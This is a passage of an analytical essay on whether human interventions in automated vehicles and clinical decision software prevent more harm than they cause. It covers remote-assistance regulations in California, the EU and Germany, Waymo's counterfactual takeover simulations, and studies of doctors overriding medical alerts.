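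California has filled part of the gap. Companies there must train and certify each assistant for the specific type of request the assistant will handle. When they apply for a driverless permit, their safety cases must describe what triggers a request, what the assistant sees, the average and maximum delays, and how they tested that their operations still work with those delays. Aurora and Tesla, by contrast, gave the senator no delay figures.

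The rules don't settle the senator's complaint about driving licences. They require an assistant to have "a valid driver's license" but don't specify that it must be American, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who hold local licences, may qualify. According to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the earlier rule required remote operators to hold the proper class of licence for the vehicle they were operating, so the new requirement for assistants looks looser in that respect.

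California also changed which interventions companies must report. They previously had to report every time a test driver switched off the automation, called a "disengagement". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included precautionary takeovers and gave little meaningful information about safety. Companies now report takeovers only when the driver was responding to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably.

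That makes sense for measuring how reliable the software is, but the Mountain View takeover was precautionary, with no known failure. If the motorcycle had not been there, the new rule would not have required a report, and regulators would have less information about how often such takeovers happen. The EU rules, by contrast, require the vehicle to record every request to a remote operator and every input from one, with the time and, where appropriate, the reason.

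### Whether anyone must show that an override is safe

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", but the Act attaches no such condition to an override.

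A provider must also manage the system's risks in general, which could include bad overrides. The Act requires providers to make users aware that they may rely too much on the machine. It covers the opposite mistake, overruling a machine that was right, less directly.

These requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments negotiated in 2026, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

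None of these dates directly affects the taxi, because the Act exempts road vehicles from Article 14. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) shows how those rules treat overrides in automated parking. In one test, a person inside a moving vehicle uses its controls to override the system. The test's stated purpose is to show that the override works, and driving then continues "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". The approval authority sets the pass mark using the general safety requirements, so it could still fail a vehicle whose override was dangerous.

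The EU rules for remote operators come closer to requiring safety. Under their definition, an operator may approve a manoeuvre or request a stop "provided it is safe to do so". The definition doesn't specify who decides whether it is safe, and an operator who has misread the scene will think it is.

Under Regulation 157, a driver's steering input overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which screens out accidental touches. The regulation also permits, but doesn't require, the car to reduce or suppress input above that threshold if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. A car with that function could have suppressed a swerve like the one at Mountain View.

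Regulation 152, on emergency braking, gives the driver more power than Regulation 157 does. A car could probably ignore a light touch on the accelerator, because only a conscious action counts as taking control. But ignoring a floored accelerator for a full second, as in the earlier example, would be hard to reconcile with the driver's right to take control at any time. The difference between the regulations is reasonable, because a driver in an ordinary car should have been watching the road, while a driver using a Regulation 157 system may have been watching a film.

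German law goes furthest, requiring a driverless vehicle to check any manoeuvre its technical supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must also reach that condition by itself when the supervisor switches off automated driving.

The German rule would catch an order to drive into a cyclist whom the vehicle had detected. It might not have caught the Austin error, because the agent supplied a wrong fact, which is harder for a vehicle to check than a manoeuvre.

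None of these texts explicitly asks a designer to compare what would happen with an operator's input and without it.

### Fixed rules or a safety argument

Fixed rules are easier to check, because an inspector can confirm that a vehicle records every remote input or moves no faster than 6 km/h. Every company also has to meet the same requirements. Without them, a company that keeps its taxis waiting for better evidence may lose passengers to one that accepts more risk.

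Under the EU rules, a vehicle with both manual and driverless modes may switch between them only while standing still. This rules out rushed takeovers at speed, which are a serious hazard in other cars. The rule wouldn't work for a motorway system that needs its driver's help while moving.

Regulators tend to write rules about what they can easily measure. A limit on network delay would be simple to enforce, yet in the earlier left-turn example, the agent's four seconds of thinking mattered far more than the half-second of delay. A rule can also introduce a hazard, as California's might by requiring a stop in the current travel path.

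A safety argument can address the particular design. If a taxi can drive off after a single wrong "No" from an operator, its developers can explain how often that happens and what else would stop the taxi. California's DMV chose this approach partly because it found no single overarching standard for automated driving. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework, which suggests that detailed requirements written now could soon need changing.

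The weakness of a safety argument is that the company writes it. A company that never considered a wrong answer about a school bus could submit a long, persuasive argument that doesn't mention that possibility. California asks the company to describe its supporting evidence rather than submit all of it, partly because there may be so much. The DMV can consult outside experts, but Covington points out that the rules don't define the "unreasonable risk" that the company must rule out.

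Regulators could reduce this weakness by specifying which questions a company's safety case must answer, without prescribing the answers. For each command an operator can give, the company would have to explain what the vehicle does if the command is wrong or late, and whether doing nothing would have been safer. Companies that use STPA already produce much of this analysis. The regulator could then compare it with the recorded interventions and ask about any dangerous command the company had left out.

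## Whether interventions prevent more harm than they cause

A safety case could cover every command an operator can give and still not show that people should have those commands at all. That depends on a sum:

net benefit = harm prevented − harm caused − harm from missed interventions

A missed intervention is one that the operator should have made but didn't. It belongs in the comparison of harm prevented and harm caused only if the machine is running because someone is supposed to be watching it. If a company would have put the same car on the road with nobody watching, a missed intervention leads to the same outcome as having no operator.

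NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the robotaxi company Avride lists 16 crashes, one of them with an alleged minor injury. Every car had an operator in the driver's seat, but according to The Next Web, the operator tried to intervene in only one crash. Avride presumably would not have run that software without operators in the cars, so the crashes count against relying on operators to intervene.

### Why crash records mislead

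Harmful and missed interventions can both lead to a crash report, but successful ones usually leave no public record. Tesla's successful remote rescues leave none, and Avride's reports don't include crashes that its operators may have prevented. Relying only on such reports would therefore understate how often operators help.

Recording every takeover helps, but it isn't enough to show whether interventions prevent more harm than they cause. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using driver assistance on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

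A closing gap keeps closing until someone has braked for long enough, whoever is in control, so this result doesn't show that the drivers did worse than the assistance would have done in the same five seconds. Wang and Zhou also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the assistance let the car close in faster than the researchers' model of human braking predicted. This suggests that many of the takeovers had a sensible reason, though not that they prevented a crash.

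### Replaying the scene without the takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if the person had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how Waymo does this:

1. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from before the takeover, and let it continue in simulation.
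2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, and check again.

The third step matters because the other road users were reacting to the takeover, as at Mountain View. Suppose a car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains speed, so the driver behind doesn't slow down. In a plain replay, the software slows the car and the one behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

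Schwall and colleagues applied this method to a whole fleet. Their paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with test drivers in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and 2020. It reports 47 contacts with other road users, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Waymo would not expect severe injuries from any of them, though five of the simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag.

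### What the simulated contacts imply about test drivers

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the simulation showed they would have been worse without the takeover. The test drivers therefore prevented 27 contacts and made two less severe. One of the 18 other actual contacts involved a driverless car. Excluding that one, there were 19 contacts with test drivers, against an estimated 46 without them, a reduction of about 59%.

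In four of the simulated contacts, another vehicle tried to pass on the right as the Waymo prepared to turn right. The test driver's interventions look good because, in simulations without them, the software made the turn and the vehicles touched.

In more than 99.9% of switch-offs, the simulation showed no contact if automated driving had stayed on. Since switching it off prevented 27 contacts, there must have been more than 27,000 switch-offs, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. If even one in 1,000 had caused a contact, the harm could have cancelled the benefit.

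In most of the actual contacts, another vehicle ran into a Waymo that was stopped or moving slowly, which suggests that takeovers didn't cause them. Even if bad takeovers had caused all 19 contacts, the drivers would still have prevented more than they caused. But it isn't clear whether the count would include a collision like the one at Mountain View, where the car was already in manual mode. Schwall and colleagues also give no separate figure for contacts that takeovers caused.

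The result may also not hold for newer software, because Waymo ran the simulations with the software that each car was using in 2019. As software improves, test drivers have fewer crashes to prevent, but they may still take over unnecessarily as often as before. Waymo's test drivers also had good driving records, special training and monitoring for drowsiness, so they probably did better than ordinary owners would.

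### Assumptions that could tilt the result

Takeovers look more useful than they are if we assume that other road users would have moved exactly as they did in the recording. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving programs in the same scenes, first with replayed traffic and then with traffic that could react. Reactive traffic reduced the collisions that weren't the program's fault by about 28 per 100 runs. In the replays, nearly all such collisions with vehicles were rear-end.

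Assuming that the person is inattentive has a similar effect. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) counts emergency braking as correct if a collision would have happened without it, assuming the driver had kept the same acceleration. The braking system therefore gets credit for preventing crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided.

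Other assumptions make takeovers look less useful. In a pilot test for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a standard car-following model produced no contacts because its default drivers kept large gaps. Simulators trained on video can fail in other ways, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) checks whether they reproduce a collision or instead make another road user swerve or vanish. Schwall and colleagues also leave out any collision after the first impact.

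Whether an intervention prevents more harm than it causes can depend on reaction time. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill after losing its connection. The car behind hit it in 86% of the selected scenes when the following driver took 2.5 seconds to react, but in about 10% under another set of assumptions.

Whether a takeover prevented a collision can depend on a single assumption about the other driver. In one of Waymo's simulated contacts, a car came the wrong way at night, the Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved. That seems reasonable, but an alert driver might have avoided the collision even without the takeover.

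### Later work

Schwall and colleagues modeled one reaction for each situation and suggested using a range instead. In *Fractional Collisions* (2025), Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues from the robotaxi company Nuro simulate many possible reactions and weight each by its likelihood, so a scene might count as 0.2 of an injury crash and 0.3 of a crash with only property damage. On more than 300 reconstructed crashes and near-crashes, their total came within 1% of the real number.

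They then applied the method to 250,000 miles of data from test vehicles. The conflicts that the software caused amounted to an estimated 0.4 injury crashes and 1.7 property-damage crashes. These figures estimate the software's risk but don't separate the takeovers that helped from those that did harm. Waymo has also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, to simulate its software's driving, but this work also provides little evidence about takeovers.

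No company appears to have published how many takeovers were harmful according to its own simulations. Any company that routinely runs these simulations could count those takeovers.

### The missing number of interventions

Even less is known about remote operators. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned kept their number of interventions secret, so nobody outside them can calculate how often an intervention goes wrong.

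Suppose crash reports show that remote operators caused ten crashes in a year, and that one intervention in 2,000 prevents a crash of the same severity. This example leaves out missed interventions.

| Interventions in the year | Crashes caused per intervention | Crashes prevented | Net crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 | −9 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 490 |

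The same ten crash reports could come from a dangerous service or a very valuable one. The one-in-2,000 figure matters just as much, and estimating it would require simulation. For remote assistance, the true figure may be much lower, because many answers probably prevent a delay rather than a crash.

The senator's office wanted the number mainly to judge how autonomous the cars are. A high number would make the cars look less autonomous, but it would also mean a lower operator error rate for the same number of crashes. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to withhold a figure that might make their operators look safer.

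### What medicine has measured

Hospitals have better records of people overruling machines. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can override these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

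*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers three years of drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% appropriate. That share may have been higher among other clinicians.

In one intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, actual or potential adverse drug events were more common after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate (16.5 per 100) than after those they judged appropriate (2.74 per 100). But these rates can't show whether obeying every alert would have been safer, because not getting a drug can also harm a patient.

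*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes closer to the needed comparison because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images and then saw an AI system's suggestions, which differed from theirs in 499 cases.

| Response to the AI's different diagnosis | Cases | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
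| Rejected it | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

Clinicians rejected the AI's suggestion in 104 cases. The AI must have been wrong in the 33 where they were right, but it may have been right or wrong in the other 71. Rejecting its suggestions therefore improved accuracy only if the AI was right in fewer than 33 of the 104 cases. It was right in 96% of the cases where clinicians accepted its answer, but the cases where they rejected it may have been harder.

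Medical studies can also measure how often people fail to intervene. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* found potentially harmful advice in 115 AI responses, or 7.8% of those reviewed. Evaluators judged that clinicians fully adopted the advice in 25 of these cases, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. Clinicians therefore followed the potentially harmful advice at least partly in 58% of cases.

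These rates don't transfer to vehicles, because a doctor usually has longer to think than a driver, and rejecting a suggestion doesn't involve taking over a moving machine. But vehicle studies could use the same method of counting every override and having someone else judge a sample.

### Keeping broad powers

People can sometimes deal with failures that nobody foresaw, as the crew did when they switched off the stabiliser motor the day before the Lion Air crash. A system that allowed only the commands its designers expected to be useful might have stopped them. One intervention of that kind can prevent more harm than many minor car park collisions cause.

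This position depends on how many severe crashes interventions prevent. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to measure the rate of severe crashes, so for now its supporters must rely mainly on individual cases. These cases can show that broad powers sometimes save lives, but not how often those powers cause deaths.

### Narrowing them

If most of the harm comes from a few commands, designers can restrict those and keep most of the benefit. For example, a remote agent could still stop a car or describe what is ahead, but one answer from the agent would no longer be enough to send the car past a school bus. A filter in a test car could limit sudden swerves without restricting braking.

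To choose the right restrictions, a company needs to know, for each command, who is usually right when the person and the machine disagree. Waymo is well placed to measure this for remote assistance because its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies, so it could compare the car's answer with the agent's for the same scene. The car often gets a better view a few seconds later, which could help show who was right. If agents were right in most disagreements about a command, restricting that command would do harm.

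### Removing operators

The case for removing human takeovers is that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that removing takeovers also prevents the bad ones. Waymo (2020) wrote that its early tests of systems that relied on human intervention convinced it to build cars that don't need a human driver. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that the company now calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".

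Yarin and Anand (2026) report in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that Waymo claims over 90% fewer collisions than human drivers. This supports taking the driver out of the car but not removing remote agents, because the fleet with that record still uses them. Yarin and Anand also point out that a ride can go badly wrong without a crash, and a passenger in a stranded car may need someone to intervene.

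Finding out whether interventions prevent more harm than they cause requires comparing the same software's crash rates on the same roads with and without operators. Waymo's early 65,000 driverless miles were far too few for this comparison. Over that distance, about 0.2 contacts would be expected at the rate recorded with test drivers, and about 0.5 at the rate simulated without them. The one contact that occurred is consistent with either rate. Three million driverless miles would have been enough to tell the rates apart, with about nine contacts expected at the lower rate and 23 at the higher. Waymo's driverless fleet passed that distance long ago, but a fair comparison also needs supervised miles with the same version of the software.
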